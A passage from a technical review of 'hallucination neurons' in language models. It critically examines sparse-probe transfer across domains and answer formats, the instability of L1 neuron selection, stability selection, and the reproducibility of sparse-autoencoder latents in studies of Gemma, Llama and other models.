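The selected neurons beat the random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Average accuracy across the models fell from 78.8% on TriviaQA to 71.4% on BioASQ, so the probe kept about three quarters of its margin above chance. On NQ-Open it kept about two thirds. The TriviaQA score may be slightly too high if it came from the same held-out examples used to set the penalty, which the paper does not specify. The procedure the paper describes uses no labels from the other three datasets.

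The high scores on invented entities are harder to interpret. When asked who makes a medicine that doesn't exist, a model responds correctly if it says so or declines to answer, and falsely if it names a manufacturer. A probe might separate the two responses by detecting whether the model gave an answer, which could be easier than telling a right name from a wrong one. This would help explain why even random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

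Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, with 43.1% accuracy against 50.6% for random neurons. On a balanced test set, that accuracy means the probe flagged true responses about 14 percentage points more often than false ones. The probe has only about nine neurons, so a change in the behaviour of one or two could cause this.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture general patterns of hallucination rather than quirks of one dataset. Their results support this for short factual answers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* found similar transfer in a replication on Gemma 3 4B, where a probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. But all three datasets ask for facts that the model has to recall, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of task.

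### Six domains and five models

Vaddi and Vaddi chose datasets that differ much more from one another.

| Domain | Dataset | Task | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | TriviaQA | Recall a fact | Free text |
| Legal | CaseHOLD | Identify the holding of a court case | One of five options |
| Financial | Financial PhraseBank | Judge the sentiment of a sentence | One of three labels |
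| Science | ARC-Challenge | Answer a school science question | One of four options |
| Moral | ETHICS | Make a moral judgement | One of two labels |
| Code | Devign | Decide whether code has a vulnerability | One of two labels |

They gave 1,000 questions from each dataset to five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. For each model and domain, they trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the contributions of all the MLP neurons. They then applied each probe, with fixed weights, to all six domains. This gives a 6 × 6 matrix for each model. Of the 180 scores across all five models, 150 measure transfer to a different domain. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the five models.

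| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
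| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The average is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28% of the probe's discriminative power, which is the difference of 0.220 divided by 0.783. That understates the loss, because an AUROC of 0.5 already means no discrimination. By the same calculation, a probe that fell all the way to chance would have lost only 36%. Measured from chance, the margin shrinks from 0.283 to 0.063:

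$$\frac{0.783-0.563}{0.783-0.5} = \frac{0.220}{0.283} \approx 0.78$$

About 78% of the margin is lost. This figure includes the code probes, which are weak evidence about transfer because they hardly worked on code itself. Without them, the average falls from 0.823 to 0.590, still a loss of 72% of the margin. The drop appears in every model and ranges from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini.

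### Domain or task format?

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no single mechanism and involves different neurons in different knowledge domains. This would explain the drop, but so would several other differences between the datasets.

A wrong answer means different things across the six datasets. A model that names the wrong author of a novel has made up a fact, which is the usual meaning of hallucination. But a model does not make up a fact when it calls a financial sentence neutral that the annotators called positive, disagrees with the annotators about a moral question, or guesses wrongly about a vulnerability. Probes trained on these datasets may be detecting different kinds of error, in which case their failure to transfer is not evidence about hallucination in particular.

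Answer format also varies, and could explain the one clear exception in the matrix. Legal probes averaged 0.698 on science, and science probes averaged 0.722 on law. In Mistral-7B the figures were 0.873 and 0.845, close to the 0.929 and 0.862 for probes trained on the target domain. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that legal and scientific questions both require structured reasoning. But these are also the only two multiple-choice datasets, and a probe could learn to detect uncertainty between answer options, whatever the subject. The moral and code datasets also share a format, and transfer between them was poor (0.530 and 0.508). This is weak evidence against the format explanation, because code had so little signal to transfer.

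Vaddi and Vaddi anticipate part of this objection. They accept that prompt formats or answer options could cause differences in a model's outputs, but argue that differences between neurons must come from the model's internal computation rather than merely from the evaluation set-up. This doesn't follow. The model processes the answer options as part of the prompt, so the format affects its neurons as well as its answers.

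Their data show that changing the prompt can matter a lot even when the questions stay the same. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, the score of a newly trained probe for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA rose from 0.824 to 0.995. For Phi-3.5-mini, the number of selected neurons rose from 71 to 171. Some of that increase may be noise, since even a new random seed alters the selection, but the knowledge domain can't be the cause.

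Studies that deliberately vary the prompt have found both small and large effects on how well probes transfer. *HACK* (2025) kept the TriviaQA questions but varied the prompt settings, and its hallucination probes did nearly as well across settings as within them, with a difference of less than 5%. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on one kind of arithmetic statement transferred weakly to factual statements when the prompt had no instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt included an instruction to assess whether the statement was true.

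*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating format from subject. The researchers had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write references on computer science topics and checked five fields in each: title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). Dense probes detected errors in the field they were trained on with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, but scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on the other fields. All the references were about computer science and had the same layout, so transfer can fail even within one knowledge domain. However, the type of answer differed between fields (names or numbers, for instance), and each probe read only the tokens of its own field.

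The same study also selected neurons for each field and switched them off. Switching off the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8% and year accuracy from 48.5% to 54.5%. If the gain in year accuracy is real, the same neurons can influence two kinds of error even when probes for those errors don't transfer. But each condition had only about 100 references, so a gain of six points could easily be chance.

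Some evidence does suggest that types of hallucination differ. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared the directions in activation space that separate hallucinated from correct answers. Directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.154, while directions within a single dataset were about seven times as closely aligned. The paper attributes this to the type of hallucination, but the datasets also differ in their questions and in any quirks of how they were collected. Such quirks can matter. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that the best results on one benchmark, RAGTruth, came largely from a spurious correlation, and that every method they analysed was close to random on data from a different distribution.

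### Scores below chance

Vaddi and Vaddi ran 150 cross-domain tests, and the AUROC was below 0.5 in 42 of them. The lowest was 0.210, for a probe trained on code and tested on moral questions in Nemotron-Mini-4B. They call this active interference between domains and say that neurons that predict hallucination in code predict correct answers to moral questions.

A score of 0.210 is unlikely to be sampling noise. The test had 66 examples, and if half of them were errors, the standard error for an uninformative probe would be about 0.07, which puts 0.210 four standard errors below chance. That would be surprising even for the lowest of 150 scores. The score is harder to interpret, because the same probe had barely learned to predict errors on code, where it scored only 0.563. There is therefore little reason to call its inputs hallucination neurons for code.

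As with the earlier example of a feature that changes sign, a score this far below 0.5 means that the relation to the label has reversed, not that the information is missing. The cause may have nothing to do with hallucination. Suppose a probe has learned to detect whether the model answered "yes". On one dataset the model says "yes" too readily, so "yes" makes up 70% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. The probe's AUROC for detecting errors is then

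$$0.5 + \frac{0.70-0.30}{2} = 0.70$$

On a second dataset, the model answers "no" too often, and the percentages swap. The same probe scores 0.30, although it detects "yes" just as well as before. Five of the six datasets allow only a short, fixed set of answers, so this kind of bias is plausible. A probe trained only on the model's answer would show how much of each score comes from that answer.

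Averaging over models can also hide reversals. On moral questions, legal probes score from 0.256 in Phi-3.5-mini to 0.779 in Nemotron-Mini-4B, so at least some of them were quite informative, but their average of 0.552 looks like no signal.

Vaddi and Vaddi did not refit their probes on the target domains, and they based their claim about different neurons on the fixed-weight scores rather than on a comparison of the selected lists. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows how much a test without refitting can miss. Its probes, trained on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, while a probe fitted to HaluEval reached 0.99. The new probe could use other parts of the activations, however, so its score shows that the model held the information but not that the originally chosen features did.

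Even when probes transfer poorly between pairs of datasets, one direction may still work for all of them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lie scored about 0.28 on other types of true and false statement, but a probe trained on all the domains together scored high on every dataset. The second probe had seen labels from every domain, so its success doesn't guarantee that it would work on a new one.

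Vaddi and Vaddi also warn, based on the below-chance scores, that suppressing neurons selected in one domain might increase hallucination in another. Their own intervention doesn't support this. When they multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, the rate of wrong answers changed by less than half a percentage point at both extremes, within and across domains.

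### Measurement and tuning

Vaddi and Vaddi present their work as a follow-up to *H-Neurons*, but they used a simpler score. They multiplied a neuron's activation by the length of its column and left out both the absolute value and the division by the layer's output:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = a_j\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2$$

If a different prompt format doubles all the activations in a layer, the original CETT stays the same, but this version doubles. A probe that combines several layers could then give some of them too much weight on the new dataset. The paper's description also doesn't restrict the scores to answer tokens, and it lists 917,000 features for Llama-3.1-8B, twice the 458,752 neurons implied by its own layer count and width. Nobody has measured how these differences affect transfer, so the study isn't a direct test of the neurons that Gao and colleagues found.

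Tuning the penalty could also have exaggerated the gap between within-domain and cross-domain scores. Vaddi and Vaddi chose among five penalty strengths by fivefold cross-validation on the source domain. They call the within-domain scores held-out, but they don't explain in the main text or appendix how they divided the questions, so they may have used test examples in tuning. That would raise only the within-domain scores.

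Any such effect appears to be small. The appendix reports cross-validation scores averaging 0.80 across the same 30 combinations of model and domain, slightly above the 0.783 in the main results. The penalty selects neurons afresh in each training fold, so these scores aren't affected by the error of choosing features before splitting. Tuning can't have raised them much either, because there were only five settings to choose from.

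Individual cells are much less reliable than the averages because the test sets have only 26 to 264 examples. With classes of equal size, the standard error of an uninformative probe's AUROC is about 0.12 for the smallest set and 0.04 for the largest. The smallest set, which contains moral questions, produced an exception to the general pattern. Llama-3.1-8B's trivia probe scored 0.876 on it, higher than the 0.805 of the probe trained on moral questions, but neither score is reliable with 26 examples.

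The appendix also contains a second set of within-domain scores, with confidence intervals, that doesn't always match the first. For financial questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the score is 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in the appendix, with an interval from 0.529 to 0.777. Six of the 30 main scores fall outside the corresponding intervals in the appendix. The two sets have nearly the same average (0.78 and 0.79), so the overall drop is not in doubt, but claims about particular pairs of domains need better data.

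### What a decisive test would hold constant

To show that hallucination neurons depend on the knowledge domain, an experiment would have to change only the subject of the questions. Every question, whether about law, finance or biology, should ask for a fact that the model has to recall, so that every wrong answer is the same kind of error. The prompt, the form and length of the answer, the rule for judging it and the treatment of refusals should be identical across domains. The researcher should also compute the same CETT score at the same tokens, and match the domains for difficulty and number of examples. With about 420 right and 420 wrong answers per domain, the standard error at chance would be 0.02.

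A transfer test can mislead if every domain uses the same format and that format reveals the label. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to detect lies about one subject and tested them on others, and all six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. But every lie followed a prompt that proposed a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probes could succeed by recognising the game. In a test of hallucination, right and wrong answers should therefore come from the same prompts, and each possible answer should be right as often as it is wrong.

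The most informative design would test every subject in two formats, for example by asking the same legal and scientific questions as both free text and multiple choice. If probes transfer across subjects but not formats, the transfer between law and science was probably due to their shared multiple-choice format. If they transfer across formats but not subjects, Vaddi and Vaddi's explanation becomes much more likely.

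The experiment would also have to distinguish a failure of the selected neurons from a failure of their weights. The researcher would select neurons and tune the penalty on the source domain alone, then test that probe on the target domain. They would also refit the probe on target training data using the same neurons, and compare it with probes fitted to the same number of random neurons and to neurons selected on the target. If the refitted probe performs nearly as well as the one using target-selected neurons, and the random-neuron probe doesn't, the two domains share informative neurons and only the weights failed to transfer. If the refitted probe does no better than the random-neuron probe, the selection is specific to the source domain.

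## Whether a second selection finds the same neurons

Calling a neuron a "hallucination neuron" implies not only that it helps a probe detect false answers, but also that repeating the search on other questions or a fresh sample would find it again. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and got partly different lists of neurons each time, although the resulting probes still transferred between datasets. The way an L1 penalty treats correlated neurons may explain much of this.

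### Two neurons with one signal

Suppose neurons P and Q respond to the same property of an answer and have a correlation of 0.98 across the training examples. In one sample, P's correlation with the label is 0.46 and Q's is 0.45. Every variable is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the probe minimises half the mean squared error, instead of the logistic loss, plus an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.10$.

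With P alone in the probe, its weight is its correlation with the label minus the penalty, or 0.36. Q gets a weight only if its covariance with the part of the label that P leaves unexplained is greater than 0.10. That covariance is

$$0.45 - 0.98 \times 0.36 \approx 0.097$$

so Q's weight is exactly zero. With 200 examples, chance alone typically moves the gap between the two label correlations by about 0.01, and another sample can easily reverse it. Q then gets the weight of 0.36 and P gets zero. The two selections have a Jaccard similarity of 0, but the two probes give almost identical scores.

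Statisticians had long observed this behaviour in the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved it for a simple case with two equally good stand-ins for a hidden signal and one weaker, independent variable. As the penalty falls, the lasso typically picks one stand-in and then the weaker variable, leaving out the other stand-in. With enough data, it picks each stand-in in about half of samples.

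Unlike L1, an L2 penalty favors splitting weight between identical neurons. Dividing a weight $w$ equally between two of them leaves the L1 penalty at $|w|$ but halves the L2 penalty from $w^2$ to $w^2/2$. An L2 probe therefore uses both neurons, along with every weak one. The elastic net adds the two penalties, so it can drop weak neurons and still keep correlated ones. The table gives the weights for P, Q and a nearly useless neuron R, whose correlation is 0.05 with the label and zero with P and Q. Each penalty has a strength of 0.10.

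| Penalty | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Elastic net | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0 |

The elastic net selects more neurons than L1 and has two penalty strengths to tune instead of one. The L1 list is often the better choice for a detector that has to be small and use little compute, but it is weak evidence about which neurons matter.

### Stability selection

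Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed repeating the selection many times and keeping only the features that come up often. The researcher draws a random half of the training examples, runs the selection rule on it and records the result. After about 100 repeats, the researcher keeps every feature whose selection frequency reaches a threshold $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. If the rule picks $q$ of $p$ features on average, the expected number $V$ of noise features that pass satisfies

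$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

For ten neurons out of 348,160 and a threshold of 0.6, the bound is 100 / (0.2 × 348,160), or about 0.0014. It assumes that the rule does no worse than random guessing and that all noise features are interchangeable. The second assumption is doubtful for neurons in different layers. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

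One of their examples used 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so any relation between a shuffled gene and the outcome was accidental. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were all unshuffled. When they also varied each gene's penalty at random, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

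Stability selection works less well when several features carry the same signal. P and Q would each appear in about half of the repeats, so a threshold of 0.6 would exclude both, even though one or the other would appear every time. Faletto and Bien simulated a similar case with ten features that closely tracked a strong hidden signal, ten weaker signals and 80 noise features. Many of the weaker signals were selected more often than the features tracking the strong one, and for most model sizes stability selection predicted less accurately than the lasso alone.

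Their remedy is to group correlated features and count how often the rule selects at least one member of the group. P and Q, as a group, would then have a frequency of 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had also mentioned counting sets of related variables this way. Neither version protects against a spurious correlation present throughout the source dataset.

### Repeating the search on Gemma 3 4B

Cavus and colleagues largely followed the selection procedure of *H-Neurons*, including a filter for questions the model answers consistently, but labelled whole responses instead of tokens. On TriviaQA the probe kept nine neurons in the main run and ten in a repeat run, which they used for most diagnostics. It kept eight on BioASQ and four on NQ-Open.

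| Dataset | Selected neurons | With an unselected partner above 0.7 | Mean Jaccard across resamples | Also in an L2 list of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron left out of the probe. The strongest correlation was 0.973, close to that between P and Q. At 0.7, however, two neurons share only about half their variance, so one may be a poor substitute for the other.

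Part of the correlation also comes from the label. Two neurons that each separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.90 have an overall correlation of about 0.45, even if they are uncorrelated within each class. Computing the correlations within each class would remove this effect. Cavus and colleagues also give no figure for randomly chosen neurons, which may have close partners just as often. A more direct test would be to swap each selected neuron for its closest partner, refit the probe and measure how much the score falls.

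To test stability, they drew five bootstrap resamples from the training set, with replacement and each the same size as the set, and ran the selection on each. Two lists of ten neurons with a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 share about six neurons. Two random lists would almost never share even one, so the search finds something repeatable. But neurons selected on a new dataset would probably overlap less than these figures suggest, because any two resamples share about 40% of the original examples.

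Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar level of agreement in their study of six subject areas. They retrained each probe with five random seeds, and the mean Jaccard similarity between the selected sets of neurons was 0.467, ranging from 0.351 to 0.640 across 60 combinations of model, domain and prompt style. They take this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal rather than chance in one initialisation.

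The figure is surprisingly low if only the seed changed. An L1 logistic regression on continuous data almost always has a single best solution, so a solver that converges should return the same neurons. Either the seed also changed the training examples or the solver stopped early, and the paper doesn't specify which. If the solver stopped early, some of the disagreement comes from the solver rather than the neurons.

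The comparison with an L2 penalty gave the least agreement. Cavus and colleagues refitted each probe with an L2 penalty, ranked the neurons by the size of their weights and selected the same number of top neurons as the L1 probe had kept. Only 0–25% of the L1 neurons were among them. They interpret this as typical of L1 selection from correlated clusters. That is plausible, but an L2 ranking isn't a neutral standard. If 20 near-copies carry a strong signal, each gets only about a twentieth of the weight, and a single neuron with a weaker signal can rank above all of them. The low overlap shows that the selection depends on the penalty, but not which selection is better.

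### Switching the neurons off

Correlated neurons could still affect the model's answers differently. Cavus and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0 or 2 and measured accuracy on 500 held-out questions, with five seeds. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons from the same layers. They tested Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model, on BioASQ.

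| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in Gemma (p < 0.001) and 0.9 in MedGemma (p = 0.026), compared with the unaltered models. Switching off random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.4 points and raised MedGemma's by 1.8, twice as large a change as the selected neurons produced in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce, but neither p-value tests the difference between selected and random neurons.

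Suppressing the neurons and amplifying them both lowered accuracy in both models. If these neurons caused hallucination, suppressing them should have raised accuracy, so the result looks more like mild general disruption. The selected set may also mix neurons with opposite effects, because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, while the original study called only those with positive weights "H-Neurons". Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether the models' other abilities suffered, and they call this the most important follow-up.

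### Overlap between datasets

The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists share four neurons (a Jaccard similarity of 0.286), and the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists share one (0.077). The BioASQ and NQ-Open lists share none, so no neuron appears in all three.

Cavus and colleagues tested each overlap against random draws from all 348,160 neurons. For TriviaQA and NQ-Open the calculation is short. Each of NQ-Open's four neurons has a probability of 10/348,160 of being among TriviaQA's ten, so the probability of at least one match is approximately

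$$4 \times \frac{10}{348{,}160} \approx 0.00011$$

The paper gives 0.0001 and calls the overlap significant. By this standard, a single shared neuron is always enough for lists of this size.

The standard is weak because no selection rule draws uniformly from every neuron in a model. Many neurons are inactive or irrelevant when a model answers a factual question. The probability of at least one match would be about 0.04 if only 1,000 neurons were realistic candidates, and 0.19 if only 200 were. The four neurons selected on both TriviaQA and BioASQ are much stronger evidence. Even with 1,000 candidates, the probability of exactly four matches would be about 0.0000003.

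One of those four, neuron 4,146 in layer 16, was also among the seven selected in MedGemma on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for further experiments but don't claim that it alone encodes hallucination.

A small p-value shows only that two lists agree more than chance would predict. Judging whether the datasets need different neurons requires comparing the overlap between them with the overlap between resamples of one dataset. The overlap between TriviaQA and BioASQ is 0.286, compared with 0.47 and 0.69 for resamples within a single dataset. Since the resamples also fall short of a perfect 1, some of the disagreement between datasets is ordinary instability. The overlap of 0.077 between TriviaQA and NQ-Open is far below the resampling figures for either dataset, but one of the lists has only four neurons, so two more matches would have raised the overlap to 0.27.

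### Transfer without shared neurons

Cavus and colleagues also tested each Gemma probe, with its weights fixed, on the other datasets. The table gives the AUROC, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) in brackets.

| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | **0.811** (0.712) | 0.868 (0.781) | 0.721 (0.653) |
| BioASQ | 0.626 (0.502) | **0.969** (0.913) | 0.646 (0.500) |
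| NQ-Open | 0.684 (0.622) | 0.809 (0.540) | **0.702** (0.676) |

Every transfer has an AUROC above 0.5, including both transfers between BioASQ and NQ-Open, whose lists share no neurons. Overlap also predicts the score poorly. TriviaQA and BioASQ have the largest overlap, but transfer between them gives the highest score (0.868) in one direction and the lowest (0.626) in the other.

Near-copies such as P and Q can explain transfer between lists that don't overlap, if the near-copies carry the same signal on both datasets. Alternatively, several unrelated signals may predict false answers on both datasets, with each selection finding only some of them. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could count a neuron as shared if the other list contains it or a near-copy of it. If the overlap then rose to the level seen between resamples, near-copies would be the better explanation.

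The asymmetry between TriviaQA and BioASQ needs a different explanation. The BioASQ probe scored 0.969 on its own dataset and at most 0.646 elsewhere, so it may rely partly on something particular to BioASQ, such as the form or length of the answers. The TriviaQA probe may use a weaker but more general signal that also separates BioASQ's responses well.

Cavus and colleagues write that the TriviaQA probe's score of 0.868 on BioASQ exceeds "its own in-domain performance on BioASQ". The score is higher than the 0.811 that the same probe reached on TriviaQA, but well below the scores of probes trained on BioASQ, which were 0.969 in this comparison and 0.974 in the main results.

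The old thresholds can fail on a new dataset even when the probe still ranks answers better than chance. The BioASQ probe ranks false answers above true ones more often than not on the other two datasets, but its balanced accuracy there is 0.50, no better than giving every response the same label. The NQ-Open probe has an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ but a balanced accuracy of only 0.540. A monitor built on either probe would need some labelled examples from the new dataset to set a new threshold.

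The six transfers average 0.73, compared with 0.563 across the six domains that Vaddi and Vaddi studied. All three datasets here consist of open-ended factual questions, unlike five of the six domains, so the difference fits the view that task format limits transfer more than subject does. But the difference could also have other causes, because Cavus and colleagues tested a different model and removed every question that it answered inconsistently, which leaves clearer cases.

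### Detection and localisation

Cavus and colleagues distinguish two claims that papers on neurons often merge: detection, that a small set of neurons predicts a behaviour, and localisation, that the behaviour resides in those particular neurons. They reject localisation in the strong sense, but their results support detection on all three datasets, although only weakly on NQ-Open (AUROC 0.628 in the main run).

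They also describe their detection results as stronger than the original ones, with a gap of 0.311 on TriviaQA compared with 0.149, but the two gaps measure different things. The 0.149 matches the margin in accuracy by which Gao and colleagues' probe for Gemma-3-4B beat a probe on random neurons, while the 0.311 is an AUROC minus 0.5. The replication has no random-neuron probe, so we can't tell how much of the 0.311 depends on the selection.

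Selected neurons can also keep working in a new setting even if a new search would pick different ones. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained models to answer some questions either from a memorised association or by reasoning from the prompt. They then shifted selected neurons to push a model from one behaviour to the other. When they retrained the small add-on weights of a Llama model with a new seed and reused the original neurons, the model switched behaviour in 55–77% of cases.

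Neurons selected on an arithmetic task moved the model from memorising to reasoning on a reading task in 65.9% of cases, but neurons selected on the reading task did the same for arithmetic in only 15.4%. Shifting random neurons never succeeded, but this is a weak control because it always left the model giving neither a memorised nor a reasoned answer. Huang and colleagues didn't run a second selection, so their experiment can't show whether other neurons would have worked equally well.

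### Retraining the sparse autoencoder

Two searches of the same language model choose from the same neurons, but they may not choose from the same SAE latents, because another researcher may train a different SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than those with a TopK rule, which keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each token.

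Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. A latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues matched each SAE's latents one to one with those of the reference SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The table shows the percentage of shared latents for Gemma-2-2B.

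| Type of SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (trained with an L1 penalty) | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |

The true agreement between independently trained SAEs may be lower. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of latents, which suggests that the two training runs began from the same weights.

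Probes were affected much less than the latents. Ghosh and colleagues tested how well a single latent could classify texts, and accuracy stayed close to the reference in most settings. In one ReLU configuration with about 16,000 latents, accuracy was 0.756 after 5 million tokens and 0.805 after 500 million. They also cite research suggesting that the unstable latents carry little predictive signal and lie in subspaces that reappear after retraining. As with P and Q, the information can persist even when different units carry it.

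A finding such as "latent 2,782 detects unanswerable questions" therefore applies only to the SAE it came from. Other researchers can test it on new datasets if they use the same SAE. If they train their own, they first have to look for a matching latent, and often there won't be one.

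## Sparse autoencoder features for answerable questions

Heindrich and colleagues looked for latents that separate answerable from unanswerable questions, using an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They then tested those latents on other kinds of question. They found that the SAE contained good latents for the other datasets, but that selecting on the first dataset didn't find them.

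### Selecting single latents on SQuAD

The source dataset was SQuAD, which pairs each question with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. Heindrich and colleagues selected features using 2,000 examples, half of them answerable, and kept another 1,800 for testing. They used SAEs with about 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model.

For each latent, they fitted a slope and an intercept to predict the label from the latent's value at the last token. They used fivefold cross-validation on the 2,000 examples to find the most predictive latents. They then fitted final slopes and intercepts for the best latents and kept them fixed on every other dataset. This tests transfer with fixed weights, and the selection used no labels from the target datasets.

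The main results use each latent's value before the SAE's activation function. This value is a projection of the residual stream onto a direction, and it is rarely zero. The search found fewer useful latents when it used values from after the activation function, but the overall pattern was the same.

The four target datasets differ from SQuAD in different ways.

| Dataset | Test examples | Example | Answerable? |
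|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | A passage describes mergers of German schools from 2010/11. In what school year were they last combined? | No |
| IDK | 484 | A passage mentions a suspect's arrest. Where was the arrest? | No |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A passage reports that *Grey's Anatomy* will have a fifteenth season. Is season 14 the last? | Yes |
| Equations | 2,000 | n = 17 and u = 38. What is n × t? | No |
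| Celebrity | 600 | An article mentions the actor Gerard Butler. Do you know his age? | Yes |

The celebrity questions use a different definition of "answerable" from the others. The passage never gives Gerard Butler's age, so a question about it would be unanswerable by SQuAD's standard. Here it counts as answerable because the model should know his age from training, whereas it can't know the age of "Tania Scott", a randomly generated name. A latent that perfectly tracked whether the passage contains the answer would therefore do no better than chance on this dataset.

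### Uneven transfer

On SQuAD itself, the best layer-31 latents reached about 0.8 accuracy, while dense probes on the residual stream reached about 0.9. Some gap is unsurprising because a dense probe can adjust a weight for every dimension, while a single-latent probe has only one weight.

Transfer varied by target dataset. Several SQuAD latents and the dense probe did well on equations. A few latents matched the dense probe on IDK, and a few did well on celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. Results at layer 20 were generally worse, especially for celebrities. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference to either kind of probe, so sensitivity to small changes in wording doesn't explain these failures.

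The dense probes were also unstable. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten on different samples of the SQuAD data, and although the probes' directions were very similar, their accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly. Small differences in direction that barely affect accuracy on SQuAD can have a large effect on a dataset where activations vary along other dimensions.

Combining latents improved results on SQuAD but not on the other datasets, where larger sets did no better than the best single latent and sometimes did worse. The researchers built sets of up to five latents by adding each of the 500 best single latents to each of the 50 best smaller sets, which gives up to 25,000 candidates at each step. The comparison is demanding because identifying the best single latent for a target dataset requires that dataset's labels. But the search also chose every added latent for its value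 on SQuAD, so nothing in the search favoured latents that would help elsewhere.

Selecting latents on 2,000 BoolQ examples instead made transfer much worse in some cases. BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a question with the passage from a similar example, so they cover only one kind of unanswerable question. A latent that detects a mismatch between question and passage could do well on BoolQ without responding to an undefined variable or an unfamiliar name.

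### Missing features and missed features

A poor transfer score can mean that the SAE has no latent that separates the target's classes, in which case the remedy is a different SAE. It can also mean that a suitable latent exists but was not selected on the source dataset. A better selection rule or more varied source data is the remedy for that problem.

The target-selected ceiling helps distinguish the possible causes when a source-trained probe fails. To measure it, the researcher repeats the selection with the target's own labels and tests the chosen latents on target examples held out from that selection. A high score means the dictionary contains useful latents for that target. Two further tests narrow down the cause.

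| Source-selected latents, refitted on target | Target-selected latents | Dense probe trained on target | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Old weights or threshold |
| Poor | Good | Good | Missed feature |
| Poor | Poor | Good | Missing feature |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Little linearly readable information in the layer |

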